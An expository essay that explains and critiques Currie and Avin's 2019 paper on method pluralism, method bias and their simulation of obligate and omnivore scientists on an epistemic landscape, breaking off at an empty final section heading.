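# Currie and Avin's "Method Pluralism, Method Mismatch, and Method Bias"

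## What do Currie and Avin mean by a mismatched or biased method?

*Method Pluralism, Method Mismatch, & Method Bias* (2019) is a philosophy of science paper by Adrian Currie and Shahar Avin about what happens when a scientific community prefers a kind of evidence that does not suit its questions. Currie and Avin use both conceptual argument and a computer simulation of scientists who compete to publish. Both then worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity's survival, and a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the work. The journal *Philosophers' Imprint* accepted the paper in February 2018. Currie posted a preprint on 30 April 2018, and the journal published the final version on 30 April 2019 as volume 19, number 13.

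The paper is about science in general, despite Currie and Avin's affiliation. Its examples come from the study of past climates, ecology and medicine. It mentions catastrophic risk only in passing, and Currie discussed that subject in a companion paper. Much of Currie's research, according to The HPS Podcast, is about how scientists manage to produce knowledge in tricky circumstances, and this paper is part of that work.

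### From pluralism to bias

Currie and Avin start from method pluralism, the view that no single method is right for all of science. They use "method" to mean a strategy for producing scientific knowledge. They hold that the best strategy depends on the "epistemic situation", meaning the kind of system under study, the available evidence, theory and technology, and the social setting in which the scientists work. Palaeontologists, for example, cannot rerun an extinction the way chemists can repeat a reaction. Few philosophers of science would now dispute this pluralism, and Currie and Avin do not defend it at length. Their argument does not require the stronger view, held by some pluralists, that the world itself is disorderly and that no unified theory is possible even in principle.

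If good method depends on the situation, a scientist can use the wrong one, which Currie and Avin call method mismatch. They say its likely cause is method bias, the ideas a community holds, openly or tacitly, about what good science looks like. Referees, journals and funders pass these ideas on to individual scientists. A young researcher whose field publishes only experiments will run experiments, even on questions that experiments answer badly. Bias plausibly causes mismatch, but this is an empirical claim, and Currie and Avin offer no survey of real mismatches to support it. Expense, habit and ignorance of the alternatives could also cause mismatches.

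In the paper's abstract, "bias" is a fault, a preference for a method that clashes with the available evidence or with the scientists' aims. In the body of the paper, the term is neutral and means a community's preference for one type of evidence, whether or not it suits the situation. Currie and Avin think that communities often cannot avoid having such a preference. It may even help, because a field that makes room for a minority approach can preserve a kind of evidence that it would otherwise lose.

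Currie and Avin are unusual in treating method bias as neutral. For them, a method is good or bad only relative to a situation, so a given bias may help or hurt. Smaldino and O'Connor (2022), in *Interdisciplinarity Can Aid the Spread of Better Methods Between Scientific Communities*, start from the observation that bad methods persist in some disciplines after others have rejected them. In their formal model, reviewers favour the methods they use themselves, and this bias does harm by protecting poor methods from better ones.

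### Sharpness and independence

To judge which methods suit which situations, Currie and Avin compare methods by two properties of the evidence they yield. Both properties depend on background theory, because an observation bears on a hypothesis only when combined with other assumptions. For example, a temperature reading from deep in a borehole is evidence about the ancient climate only given a theory of how heat moves through rock.

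Sharpness is how strongly a piece of evidence supports or counts against a hypothesis. Weak or ambiguous evidence is "dull". In Currie and Avin's example of a sharp method, the hypothesis is one of many causal pathways that existing knowledge permits, so its prior probability (its probability before the new evidence) is only 0.01. Scientists spend resources refining a method, and a positive result raises the probability to 0.95. The odds go from 99 to 1 against the hypothesis to 19 to 1 in favour, a change by a factor of 19 × 99 = 1,881. That factor is the likelihood ratio, which means the result is about 1,881 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

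The definition of sharpness conflates two measures. In one sentence, sharpness is the amount by which evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. In the next, sharp evidence is evidence with a high likelihood ratio. But evidence with the same likelihood ratio can raise the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting probability. For example, a likelihood ratio of 1,881 raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.95, but adds less than 0.05 to a probability that is already 0.95.

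In their eighth footnote, Currie and Avin list three ways around this difficulty. One could make sharpness relative to the scientists' current beliefs, as well as to the hypothesis, the data and the background theory. One could ask how far the evidence would move a rational person whose prior was suitably low. Or one could drop the subjective reading of probability and treat sharpness as independent of what anyone believes. They choose none of these because, they say, their model fits a wide variety of definitions. Sticking to the likelihood ratio would have been simpler, since it does not change with the prior when the hypothesis has a single definite rival.

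Independence, by contrast, is a property of a set of evidence. The less the background theories behind the different pieces overlap, the more independent the set is. The paper's example is estimating temperatures in the distant past. Scientists can infer past surface temperatures from the temperatures at different depths of a borehole, if they correct for heat from the Earth's interior. They can also use the quantity of pollen in old sediment, which tracks how well plants were growing and so depends on temperature. The correction for interior heat may be faulty, or the way of collecting pollen may skew the sample. But these mistakes are separate, so if both sources show the same pattern of warming and cooling, the pattern is wrong only if both mistakes occurred and happened to distort the results in the same way.

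Methods can overlap to different degrees. In an example from the philosopher François Claveau, the OPERA experiment appeared to have found neutrinos travelling faster than light, and the ICARUS group tested the claim with its own detector. Both groups took their neutrinos from the same beam at CERN, so a problem with the beam could have misled both, though a problem with one detector could have misled only the group using it. Currie and Avin add that an overlap matters less when the shared theory is well established. They also concede that variety has practical limits. Results from very different procedures can be hard to translate into common terms, and sometimes they support different parts of a hypothesis without ever converging on the same claim.

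An invented example, with figures that are not Currie and Avin's, shows why independence between methods matters. The hypothesis again starts at a probability of 0.01. Each of two methods gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of only 8. One positive result raises the probability to 8/107, or about 0.075. If the second method's errors are unrelated to the first's, the two ratios multiply to 64, and a second positive result raises the probability to 64/163, or about 0.39. If the second method instead repeats the first's assumptions, and so comes out positive whenever the first does, its result adds no evidence and the probability stays at about 0.075.

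Currie and Avin stipulate a "special boost" when two independent methods agree, and the multiplication explains how such a boost arises. Two independent positives from dull methods still leave the hypothesis more likely false than true, but four would raise its probability to about 0.98, higher than the single sharp result does. Teru Miyake raised a related objection to Currie's book on geology, palaeontology and archaeology, *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018). Miyake said Currie had shown that scientists with poor traces of the past can find further sources of evidence, but had said little about whether those sources are strong enough to make up for the poor traces. Sharpness and independence at least let one put that question in numbers.

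Footnote 12 defines independence more precisely. A result E is evidence for a hypothesis H only given some background knowledge K. If K is right, E is more probable when H is true than when H is false, but if K is wrong, E is about equally probable either way. Two sources are independent when an error in the background knowledge behind one does not undermine the support from the other. For example, if the theory about pollen is wrong but the theory about boreholes is right, the two results together should still favour the hypothesis. If the sources share their background knowledge, an error in it could undermine both.

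The same footnote then offers another way to look at the matter, using a formula whose inequality sign appears to be reversed. The idea, which goes back to the philosopher Elliott Sober, is that the truth of the hypothesis explains why two independent results agree. Once we know the hypothesis is true, the first result gives no further reason to expect the second. But the printed inequality, P(E2|E1) > P(E2|E1∩H), makes the second result more probable given the first alone than given the first together with the hypothesis. For supporting evidence, it should be less probable. In the invented case, the chance of a second positive after a first is about 0.15, because the hypothesis is still probably false. If the hypothesis is also true, the chance is 0.8. The error has no wider effect, because nothing in the simulation depends on the formula.

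### Obligates and omnivores

Currie and Avin derive two kinds of scientist from the two properties. Obligates look for the sharpest evidence they can get, while omnivores look for evidence from sources that are as independent as possible. Obligates should do well where the evidential context (the sources of evidence that exist, and how good they are) contains rich sources of sharp evidence, and omnivores where evidence is dull and scattered. Currie and Avin call both strategies major simplifications of actual science, made for their model.

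The term "omnivore" comes from palaeontology. In *Marsupial lions and methodological omnivory*, Currie (2014) asked how scientists had learned so much about *Thylacoleo carnifex*, an extinct Australian predator, from incomplete remains. One team compared its limb proportions with those of other mammals and concluded that it was a medium-speed runner. Another team treated the skull as a simple lever and estimated that the animal bit as hard as an adult African lion, though it was half as long. Among living carnivores, a strong bite for the body's weight goes with large prey. A third team digitised carnivore skulls, plotted their shapes, and found that this one fell among the dog-like species that live almost entirely on meat. The mechanics of the bite and the anatomy of the skull lead to much the same conclusion. Both inferences assume that the animal followed patterns found in other carnivores,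 so even here they are only partly independent.

The terms "omnivore" and "obligate" have shifted in meaning. In the marsupial lion paper, omnivores are opportunists who build tools for very specific questions because their data are incomplete. The contrast with obligates appears in *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, in a passage that the Alignment Forum essay *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?* quotes at length. There, obligates are scientists "focused on one method or another". By 2019, an obligate is someone who pursues sharpness. These need not be the same person, since a scientist can stick to one dull method out of habit, and one who wants the sharpest possible test may change methods often. The new definitions give the simulation two quantities to measure, but they are further from the practices that inspired the words.

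Currie and Avin point to three disputes as evidence that real scientists divide in this way. The first is over the historical sciences, whose practitioners often say that they have to do science differently because they cannot experiment on the past and its traces decay. Philosophers who defend them tend to stress combining several independent sources, because sharp evidence is so hard to find.

In ecology, the dispute is about competition. Some ecologists explain the abundance of species by interactions such as those between predators and prey, and cite patterns of abundance along with many kinds of less direct evidence. "Neutral" theorists reply that this evidence does not test the explanation until someone shows that a model without such interactions could not produce the same patterns. Currie and Avin interpret this reply as a demand for sharpness, which fits well because if a pattern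 is just as probable without competition as with it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the pattern has no sharpness.

Medicine supplies the remaining dispute. Defenders of evidence-based medicine rank randomised controlled trials, and pooled analyses of such trials, above laboratory studies of how a treatment works and above reports of individual cases. Their critics want doctors and regulators to weigh all the evidence. On Currie and Avin's reading one side asks for sharpness and the other thinks that independence matters too. The fit is looser here, since a critic may want to know how a drug works for a reason that has little to do with independence, namely to judge whether it will help patients unlike those in the trial. The argument is still going on. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (2026) defends the practice of scrutinising studies of mechanisms alongside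 comparative studies such as trials, against the charge that studies of mechanisms are especially prone to bias. (Bias in that debate means a slant in the findings, not a community's taste in methods.)

Currie and Avin claim only some preliminary plausibility for these readings. They write that showing that their distinction really captures the three debates "would require significantly more argument".

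### Clinchers and vouchers

In *Are RCTs the gold standard?* (2007), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright had already drawn a distinction that looks much like theirs, between methods that clinch a conclusion and methods that merely vouch for it. With a clincher, such as an ideal randomised trial, the conclusion follows deductively from the results as long as the method's assumptions hold. But clinchers establish only narrow conclusions. A positive trial result proves that the treatment worked for at least some members of the group in the trial, and extending that conclusion to other patients takes further assumptions that the trial cannot supply. Vouchers, such as a large and varied body of evidence, have a wider range but don't prove their conclusions. In *The Lancet*, Cartwright (2011) observed that evidence-based medicine concentrates on clinchers, whereas the claims of physics rest mainly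 on many varied results that only vouch for them.

Clinching concerns the form of an argument and the scope of its conclusion. Sharpness is a matter of degree, and we measure it by taking the background theory as given. Currie and Avin therefore deny that the sharpness of evidence, or the independence of a set of evidence, determines whether it is a clincher or a voucher. They do expect very sharp evidence to have the narrow scope of a clincher.

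Cartwright also warns that one doubtful premise makes a deductive conclusion insecure, however firm the other premises are. The same is true of sharp evidence. In the earlier example, a positive result raised the probability of a hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.95. Suppose that the method detects a true hypothesis 95 times in 100 if its background theory is correct. Suppose also, with an invented figure, that there is a one-in-ten chance that the theory is mistaken, in which case a positive result turns up half the time whether or not the hypothesis is true. The same positive result then raises the probability only to about 0.15. An obligate who relies on a single theory therefore has good reason to want a second, independent line of evidence.

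Currie and Avin draw one of their clearest cases of mismatch from Cartwright's point about scope. Laboratories exclude complications, so sharp evidence is available and obligates do well there. Outside the laboratory, systems are more complex and varied, evidence is duller, and combining many sources is the better strategy. A community that still demands laboratory-style evidence there may overlook better routes to discovery and misjudge how reliable its existing results are.

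## How does their simulation work, and what did it show?

Currie and Avin simulated a community of obligates and omnivores who compete to publish, to see how evidence and bias interact. In their agent-based model, each scientist makes a series of simple choices, and Currie and Avin then look at what the whole community produced. They chose the rules and numbers by judgement, without data on real scientists, and suggest treating the result as a formalised thought experiment.

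### Epistemic landscapes

The simulated scientists work on an "epistemic landscape", an idea borrowed from evolutionary biology. Sewall Wright used a landscape to explain a difficult mathematical theory of evolution in plain terms to the 1932 International Congress of Genetics (Gavrilets, *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*). Each point on Wright's landscape is a possible genotype, and its height is that genotype's fitness. Neighbouring points are genotypes that a mutation can reach. A population that only moves uphill may end on a low hill, because the way to a higher one leads down through a valley.

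Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, turned this picture into a model of science. Their landscape represents one research topic, about as broad as the subject of a specialised conference. Each location represents an approach to that topic, which combines a research question, techniques, ways of analysing data and background theories. The height of a location represents the significance of the truths that the approach would uncover.

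Weisberg and Muldoon put three kinds of scientist on a grid of 101 by 101 locations with two hills. "Controls" look for higher ground and ignore everyone else, "followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid those approaches. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, after 80 rounds on average, while ten followers never found both. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of significant approaches the community explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that if being a maverick takes more resources, the best way to divide scientific work is probably to have many followers and a few mavericks.

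Later work undermined much of this. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in the original code for two of the three strategies. The controls, for example, should have walked in straight lines across flat ground, but they stood still there 98% of the time. Ten agents who wandered at random until they hit a hill, and then climbed it, found both peaks in 249 steps on average, compared with 6,075 for the controls. Alexander and colleagues concluded that the model does not support the claimed benefits of diversity.

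Other researchers kept the framework but changed the assumptions. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, built a landscape model in which dividing the work does help, with one restriction. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that diversity helps only when the community's problems are hard enough. Whether diversity helps in a landscape model therefore depends a good deal on how the modeller sets it up, which is a reason to examine Currie and Avin's rules closely.

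In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin had already added a funding body to an epistemic landscape and found that, on large landscapes, funding with an element of random allocation did much better than peer review. That model, like the one with Currie, is about how an institution's rules affect what scientists discover.

Currie and Avin give the landscape a new meaning. Each location is now a method, and its height is the sharpness of the evidence that the method yields. The distance between two locations is the independence of the two methods. For a larger set of methods, independence is the area of the polygon that encloses them. (Currie and Avin say that locations in the earlier model stood for topics. This is loose, since for Weisberg and Muldoon the topic is the whole landscape.)

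The new reading answers a standing complaint about these models, that neither height nor distance has a clear meaning. Alexander and colleagues, for instance, thought it unclear whether a measured distance between two research approaches would mean anything. Currie and Avin reply that distance in their model measures overlap in background theory rather than some vague similarity, though they admit that overlap needs more explanation. Their landscape also has edges, unlike Weisberg and Muldoon's grid, where a scientist who walks off one side reappears on the other. Wrapping the landscape in this way would make the methods at opposite edges neighbours.

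### What the simulated scientists do

The program builds a landscape by adding randomly shaped hills to flat ground. The height at each method's location is its potential, meaning the sharpest evidence it could give. The method's actual sharpness starts at some fraction of that. Each scientist starts at a random location and knows only the methods within five squares of it. A turn represents three months of research, which Currie and Avin call a very coarse estimate of a field season or an experimental run. Each turn, a scientist takes one of four actions.

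When a scientist explores, they jump to a random unexplored location and learn about the methods around it. Exploring represents activities such as reading the literature or doing fieldwork. Scientists remember every method they have seen but don't share this knowledge with one another.

Generating means developing a method, as when palaeontologists find new fossils or experimenters design a new experiment. The action raises the sharpness of the scientist's current location to its full potential. It also does this at one other location, chosen at random, to represent the indirect benefits of new techniques. The scientist does nothing else for the next six turns (eighteen months), and then gets first use of the improved method.

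Exploiting means collecting a piece of evidence from any method the scientist knows. Obligates choose the sharpest piece. Omnivores choose the one furthest from the evidence they already hold, as long as its sharpness is above zero. Because repeating a study brings diminishing returns, each use of a method slightly lowers its sharpness for everybody but hardly affects nearby methods. Pöyhönen's landscape is also depleted by use, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023). Weisberg and Muldoon had left depletion out of their model.

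The remaining action is to submit. A scientist whose evidence passes the publication threshold can turn it into a paper, and then starts collecting evidence again from nothing. No simulated referee reads the paper, so the threshold alone represents a community's standards.

Obligates and omnivores choose among the actions with different probabilities:

| Strategy | Explore | Generate | Exploit | Submit |
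|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligate | 1/11 | 4/11 | 4/11 | 2/11 |
| Omnivore | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

A scientist who draws an impossible action, such as submitting too little evidence, draws again from the other actions. Omnivores explore 40% of the time and obligates only 9%. Obligates put more effort into developing methods, and since each new method requires six idle turns, they spend roughly two thirds of their time waiting, compared with a little over half for omnivores.

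The two strategies also have different thresholds for publishing. In the first two experiments, an obligate may publish when the total sharpness of the evidence exceeds three times the landscape's ceiling (the greatest height its hills normally reach), while an omnivore may publish when the polygon around the evidence covers a fifth of the landscape.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the ceiling is 10, so an obligate needs a total sharpness above 30. Pieces of evidence with sharpness 9, 8 and 8 add up to only 25, but a fourth with sharpness 7 brings the total to 32, and the obligate may publish. Suppose also that the landscape is a 100 by 100 grid, with an area of 10,000, so an omnivore's evidence needs to span an area of 2,000. Evidence from methods at (10, 10), (90, 10) and (50, 70) forms a triangle with a base of 80, a height of 60 and an area of 2,400, so the omnivore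 may publish.

Neither kind of scientist's threshold depends on the virtue the other kind seeks. An obligate could meet the threshold with four neighbouring methods that enclose a single unit of area on the grid, and an omnivore could meet it with three pieces of evidence whose sharpness is barely above zero. In practice, each kind achieves some of the other's virtue, because an omnivore's distant methods are sometimes sharp and an obligate's sharp methods are sometimes far apart.

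After a set number of turns, the program counts the papers produced under each strategy, and some scientists switch to the more productive one. Currie and Avin use this process to find out which strategy does better on a given landscape with given thresholds, not to describe how real communities change.

To get a baseline for these comparisons, they first tried many combinations of landscapes, strategies and thresholds until they found some in which obligates and omnivores each settled at about half the population. These became the "neutral" settings. The numbers in the rules are therefore not entirely arbitrary, but they chose them to balance the model and did not base them on observations of scientists.

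### How the evidence affects the strategies

The first experiment varied the abundance of the landscape, which is the sum of all its heights. Currie and Avin ran the simulation 50 times for each level of abundance and recorded the share of omnivores after 150 steps, or 37.5 years if a step is one turn. Omnivores dominated landscapes with low abundance, and obligates did better as abundance rose.

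The thresholds help explain this result. In the invented example, an obligate on a rich landscape could publish after four pieces of evidence. If the sharpest available evidence had a value of only 3, the obligate would need eleven pieces to pass 30. The omnivore would still need only three, because the sharpness of the evidence doesn't affect the size of the polygon.

In the second experiment, Currie and Avin kept the abundance and the ceiling roughly constant and changed where the hills stood, again with 50 runs for each value. Omnivores did well when the hills could stand anywhere, but the population shifted further towards obligates the more the hills were concentrated in the centre. Geometry explains much of this result too. If every usable method on the invented grid lay in a central square of 40 by 40, even a polygon round the whole square would have an area of only 1,600, so no omnivore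 could ever publish.

Currie and Avin rightly present both experiments as checks that the model behaves as it should. They expected this pattern from the start and wrote rules that express it. The results confirm that the program works as they intended, but they aren't evidence that real palaeontologists or physicists choose their methods for these reasons.

### How publication thresholds affect the strategies

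The third experiment adds method bias, which in the model is only how easy it is to publish with one strategy compared with the other. Currie and Avin point out that an "unbiased" publisher could be one who lets the evidential context decide which strategy prospers, or one who aims for an even split and so sometimes has to work against the context. They don't choose between these meanings because the simulation needs only the thresholds.

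Currie and Avin used a landscape that strongly favours obligates, with abundant and tightly clustered evidence, and varied the area that omnivores had to cover before publishing. At the usual threshold of a fifth of the landscape, almost no omnivores survived. Some survived when the threshold was much lower, but even at the lowest threshold they made up less than a quarter of the community. The total independence of the published evidence rose and fell with the number of omnivores.

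The lowest thresholds for omnivores also reduced the total sharpness of the community's evidence. Raising the omnivores' threshold from 0.20 to 0.25 of the landscape seemed to increase total sharpness slightly, although hardly any omnivores were left to drive out. Currie and Avin suggest that the stricter rule removed a few lucky omnivores who would otherwise have survived, and they take the increase as a sign that bias can make a community more focused as well as more diverse. The increase is small compared with the error bars, though, so it may not be real.

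Next they changed the threshold for obligates and left the omnivores' threshold alone. This had no clear effect on total independence, whether they made publishing easier or harder. A likely reason, which Currie and Avin do not give, is that omnivores on this landscape can hardly publish under their usual threshold. Slowing down the obligates does not change that, whereas lowering the omnivores' own threshold lets them publish more.

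This contrast leads to the paper's most practical suggestion, worded in the conclusion as "make it easier for the little guy, not harder for the big guy". Helping a method that does not suit the evidential context does more to preserve it than hindering the favoured method.

Currie and Avin say that the model is too idealised to apply directly to science policy, and they offer this advice as a template for a testable causal hypothesis. For example, in a discipline that values sharp experiments, the hypothesis predicts that lowering journals' standards for papers that combine varied evidence would have a larger effect than raising their standards for experimental papers. They expect many conceptual and practical difficulties in testing this.

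### What bias costs

Currie and Avin used the last set of simulations to examine what a community loses when it favours one strategy. They compared three landscapes (neutral, omnivore-favouring and obligate-favouring) under three publishing regimes. Each cell below gives the total sharpness of the evidence, then its total independence, both relative to the neutral landscape without bias, which scores 1 on each.

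| Landscape | No bias | Bias for omnivores | Bias for obligates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1, 1 | 0.68, 1.38 | 1.72, 0.47 |
| Omnivore-favouring | 0.31, 1.69 | 0.31, 2.04 | 0.46, 1.54 |
| Obligate-favouring | 11.37, 0.17 | 9.08, 0.38 | 11.93, 0.16 |

Sharpness depends far more on the landscape than on the bias. An obligate-favouring landscape yields at least nine times as much sharpness as the neutral baseline under every regime, because it contains much more sharpness to find.

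Currie and Avin concentrate on cases where bias helps the scientists the landscape doesn't favour. On the obligate-favouring landscape, helping omnivores reduces total sharpness from 11.37 to 9.08 (20%) but raises independence from 0.17 to 0.38 (124%). On the omnivore-favouring landscape, helping obligates reduces independence from 1.69 to 1.54 (9%) but raises sharpness from 0.31 to 0.46 (48%). In both cases, the scarcer quality rises by a larger percentage than the more plentiful one falls. They think this is because each kind of scientist still produces some of the other kind of evidence.

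Obligates gain less from a bias in their favour when the landscape already suits them. There, the bias increases sharpness by only 5% and reduces independence, which was already low, by 6%. For omnivores on their own landscape, a bias in their favour increases independence by 21% without reducing sharpness. On the neutral landscape, a bias for omnivores gives a more even exchange, with 32% less sharpness and 38% more independence. A bias for obligates there increases sharpness by 72% but more than halves independence.

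Currie and Avin acknowledge that the model has no non-arbitrary way to add sharpness and independence together, so "overall efficiency" has no meaning within it, though they go some way towards saying that a biased community can be more efficient overall. They doubt that working scientists have such a common measure either. They conclude that if real communities show the same kind of trade-off, a dominant strategy may bring diminishing returns, and a field could gain a lot from having at least a few researchers who pursue another one.

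## How far do the results support the paper's conclusions?

Currie and Avin conclude that method bias will sometimes bring "greater gains than losses". They base this on percentages, such as the 20% of sharpness lost for a 124% rise in independence when a bias helps omnivores on the obligate-favouring landscape. That rise is large as a percentage because independence started at only 0.17. In the table's units, sharpness fell by 2.29 and independence rose by 0.21. The loss is more than twice the neutral community's whole output of sharpness, and the gain is about a fifth of that community's output of independence. On the landscape that suits omnivores, a bias for obligates also looks favourable in percentages (9% lost, 48% gained), but in units the loss and the gain were both 0.15.

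Which comparison is appropriate depends on how gains in each quality are valued. If each further unit is worth as much as the last, it makes sense to count units, and the natural overall score is the sum of the two totals. Percentages make sense if doubling a quality is always worth the same, however much of it there already is. The natural score is then the product of the totals, because proportional changes have to be multiplied rather than subtracted (a fall of 32% takes a rise of 47% to undo). The nine results have the following sums and products.

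| Landscape and score | No bias | Bias for omnivores | Bias for obligates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, sum | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.19 |
| Neutral, product | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Omnivore-favouring, sum | 2.00 | 2.35 | 2.00 |
| Omnivore-favouring, product | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Obligate-favouring, sum | 11.54 | 9.46 | 12.09 |
| Obligate-favouring, product | 1.93 | 3.45 | 1.91 |

Where the landscape suits one strategy, a bias for that strategy is best if we judge by the sum, but a bias for its rival is best if we judge by the product. On the neutral landscape, the sum favors a bias for obligates, while having no bias is best by the product. The same simulations therefore support opposite policies depending on the scale, and nothing in the model determines which scale to use.

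The claim about gains and losses needs a common measure, because a gain in one quality cannot exceed a loss in another unless some measure covers both. Currie and Avin admit that they have no such measure. In footnote 27 they add that they may not need one, because the paper's main concern is how publishing rules change the make-up of a community, not how much its evidence is worth. That is a fair defence of the experiment on thresholds, which mostly counts omnivores and needs no common measure, but not of the claim about gains and losses.

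One result holds however independence is weighed against sharpness. On the omnivore-favouring landscape, a bias for omnivores raised independence without reducing sharpness. But that bias helps the strategy that already does well there, so the result supports specialising rather than the diversity Currie and Avin wanted to argue for.

### What the model leaves out

Even that gain may come from the way the model totals independence. It adds up the independence of each published paper and leaves out unpublished evidence. A lower threshold can therefore raise the totals without any extra research, because scientists publish evidence that they would otherwise still be holding when the run ends. The totals can also count the same variety twice. Suppose two omnivores each publish a paper using the same three methods, which form a triangle with an area of 2,400. Together they add 4,800 to total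 independence, although the community's evidence still spans only 2,400. The totals therefore do not measure how independent the pooled evidence is, which a reader trying to settle the hypothesis would want to know.

The model measures independence by the area of the polygon that methods form, so two methods always score zero, however far apart they are. Even the paper's own example of boreholes and pollen has no independence by this measure. Currie and Avin expect their results to hold for any account of independence that lets one assign distances between sources. But the results also depend on the rule that turns those distances into a score for a set of methods. If the score were the average distance between methods, for instance, an omnivore could publish after two pieces of evidence instead of three.

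A more basic limit is that no hypothesis in the model is true or false. The simulated scientists hold no beliefs and their results never conflict, so they cannot be mistaken. In the "bandit" models that Kevin Zollman introduced to philosophy of science (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), by contrast, scientists choose between two theories, one of which is better, and revise their beliefs as data come in. A tightly connected community can settle on the worse theory because misleading early results reach everyone and the better theory loses its supporters. Later work found that this happens only when the inquiry is hard, with few scientists, little data at a time and theories of nearly equal merit. Currie and Avin's simulation can show that a mixed community publishes more varied evidence, but not that it is right more often.

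A wide polygon need not mean strong support, because highly independent results can still provide little evidence. If an omnivore collects three fully independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, their combined ratio of about 1.33 raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.01 to only 0.013.

The landscape also assumes that different methods yield different evidence. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2023), in *Evidential Variety and Mixed-Methods Research in Social Science*, argue that they often do not, and that one method can yield different kinds of evidence. A randomised trial, for example, may test whether a policy works or test the mechanism by which it works. On the landscape, a method has a single position, so using it twice adds nothing to independence. Kuorikoski and Marchionni also use the example of a criminal trial to distinguish three ways variety helps. Two witnesses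 may separately report seeing the suspect, an expert may confirm that a witness had a clear view, or a ballistics expert and a psychologist may testify about different parts of the case. Only the first case resembles the independence that Currie and Avin model, and even there, Kuorikoski and Marchionni note, the reliability of each source can matter more than variety.

The match between strategies and landscapes is partly built into the model, and the experiments on bias start from landscapes chosen because they suit one strategy. Obligates and omnivores also differ in the evidence they choose, the time they give to each activity, and the test they must pass to publish, so when omnivores die out, we cannot tell which difference is responsible. Since the code is public, anyone could check by giving both kinds of scientist the same timetable and varying only their choice of evidence.

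### The defence, and other models of scientific diversity

Currie and Avin treat the model as a formalised thought experiment and do not claim that it predicts anything. It makes a complicated system definite by putting numbers on the processes that seem important. They acknowledge that their choices rest on largely untested beliefs, but they think the exercise still shows how the ideas interact and which data would be worth collecting.

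This is a respectable position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mayo-Wilson and Zollman defend such simulations on the same ground, arguing that a model needs no empirical validation if its purpose is to show that something is possible. Critics accept this for possibilities but want validation before anyone uses a model to explain real science or advise on policy. In *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, Šešelja classes most models of this type as theoretical abstractions whose main use is exploratory, though she still thinks they are valuable. The defence therefore applies to the claim that a publishing rule could keep a badly matched method in use, but not to the advice to help the little guy, which is about what would work best.

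Other models give the advice little extra support. Alexander and colleagues argued that whether scientists should divide their labour depends on features of the landscape that may be unknowable. This is a problem for an editor who wants to help the mismatched method, because the editor must first know which method that is. In Thoma's model, mixed groups do better than uniform ones, but only if scientists can change their approach easily and know enough about what others are doing. Currie and Avin's scientists, both obligates and omnivores, can jump anywhere, but they do not coordinate or tell one another which methods they have found, so Thoma's reason for expecting a benefit hardly applies.

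Some critics think that the whole family of models is too simple to bear on real science. Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*, complain that earlier models reduce discussion between scientists to passing on information, whereas real scientists respond to objections by looking for counterarguments. In their own model, theories consist of arguments that can attack and defend one another. Sharing more information generally helped, or at least did no harm, contrary to what Zollman's models had suggested. Representing debate differently was enough to change the conclusion, and Currie and Avin's model leaves debate out entirely.

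Other researchers have tried to tie such models to data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2019 model by Audrey Harnagel, who calibrated an epistemic landscape with records of real publications. In *An agent-based model of citation behavior*, Chacko, Park and colleagues (2025) simulated the growth of a scientific literature over 30 years, from a real network of about 492,000 articles to about 1.2 million. They drew the number of references in each new article from real data, and found that articles with longer reference lists went on to collect more citations. But when they started from a random network instead, they found no evidence in the citation counts that using the real network had improved the simulation, and they limit their conclusions to the model itself. Data can thus make a model's inputs realistic without making its results reliable. The overlap between two background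 theories, unlike citations, also can't be looked up in a database.

### Two arguments about plurality

A better argument for keeping weak methods does not depend on a simulation. In *Philosophical Methodology*, Baron, Dellsén and colleagues ask whether philosophers should abandon a method that has been shown to be unreliable. They model this as dividing a fixed number of researchers between two programmes, only one of which can succeed. If success is worth v whichever programme succeeds, the expected return is v(s₁(n₁) + s₂(n₂)), where s₁(n₁) is the first programme's chance of success with n₁ researchers, and likewise for the second.

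Suppose the first programme's chance of success is 0.30 with one researcher, 0.45 with two, 0.52 with three and 0.55 with four. The second programme's chance is lower with any number of researchers, at 0.10 with one and 0.15 with two. Putting all four researchers on the first programme gives a total chance of 0.55. Moving one of them to the second raises the total to 0.52 + 0.10 = 0.62, because the fourth researcher adds only 0.03 to the first programme but 0.10 to the second.

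Currie and Avin suggest something similar when they say that a dominant strategy may bring diminishing returns, but Baron and colleagues measure everything by the chance of success, which gives "gain" a definite meaning. Their argument is conditional, though. If a programme needs many people before it achieves anything and there are only enough people for one, the community should pick one. The argument also requires some idea of how each method's prospects change with investment, which they admit is hard to find out.

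Plurality may also be getting credit for benefits that come from friction between approaches. In a doctoral thesis, *Pluralism, Truth and Synthesis*, Ross (2025) examines the evolutionary synthesis of about 1920 to 1950, when biologists combined genetics with the theory of natural selection. Biologists then had many approaches and argued over them. Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, for example, disagreed about which forces drive adaptation. Ross concludes that science succeeds through striving for truth and friction between approaches, not through having many approaches. He is arguing against philosophers who hold that plurality is essential to science's success, which is a stronger view than Currie and Avin's. Still, if he is right, their simulation includes the variety but omits the friction that helps science succeed, because omnivores never tell obligates that their evidence is too narrow.

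### Are community standards part of justification?

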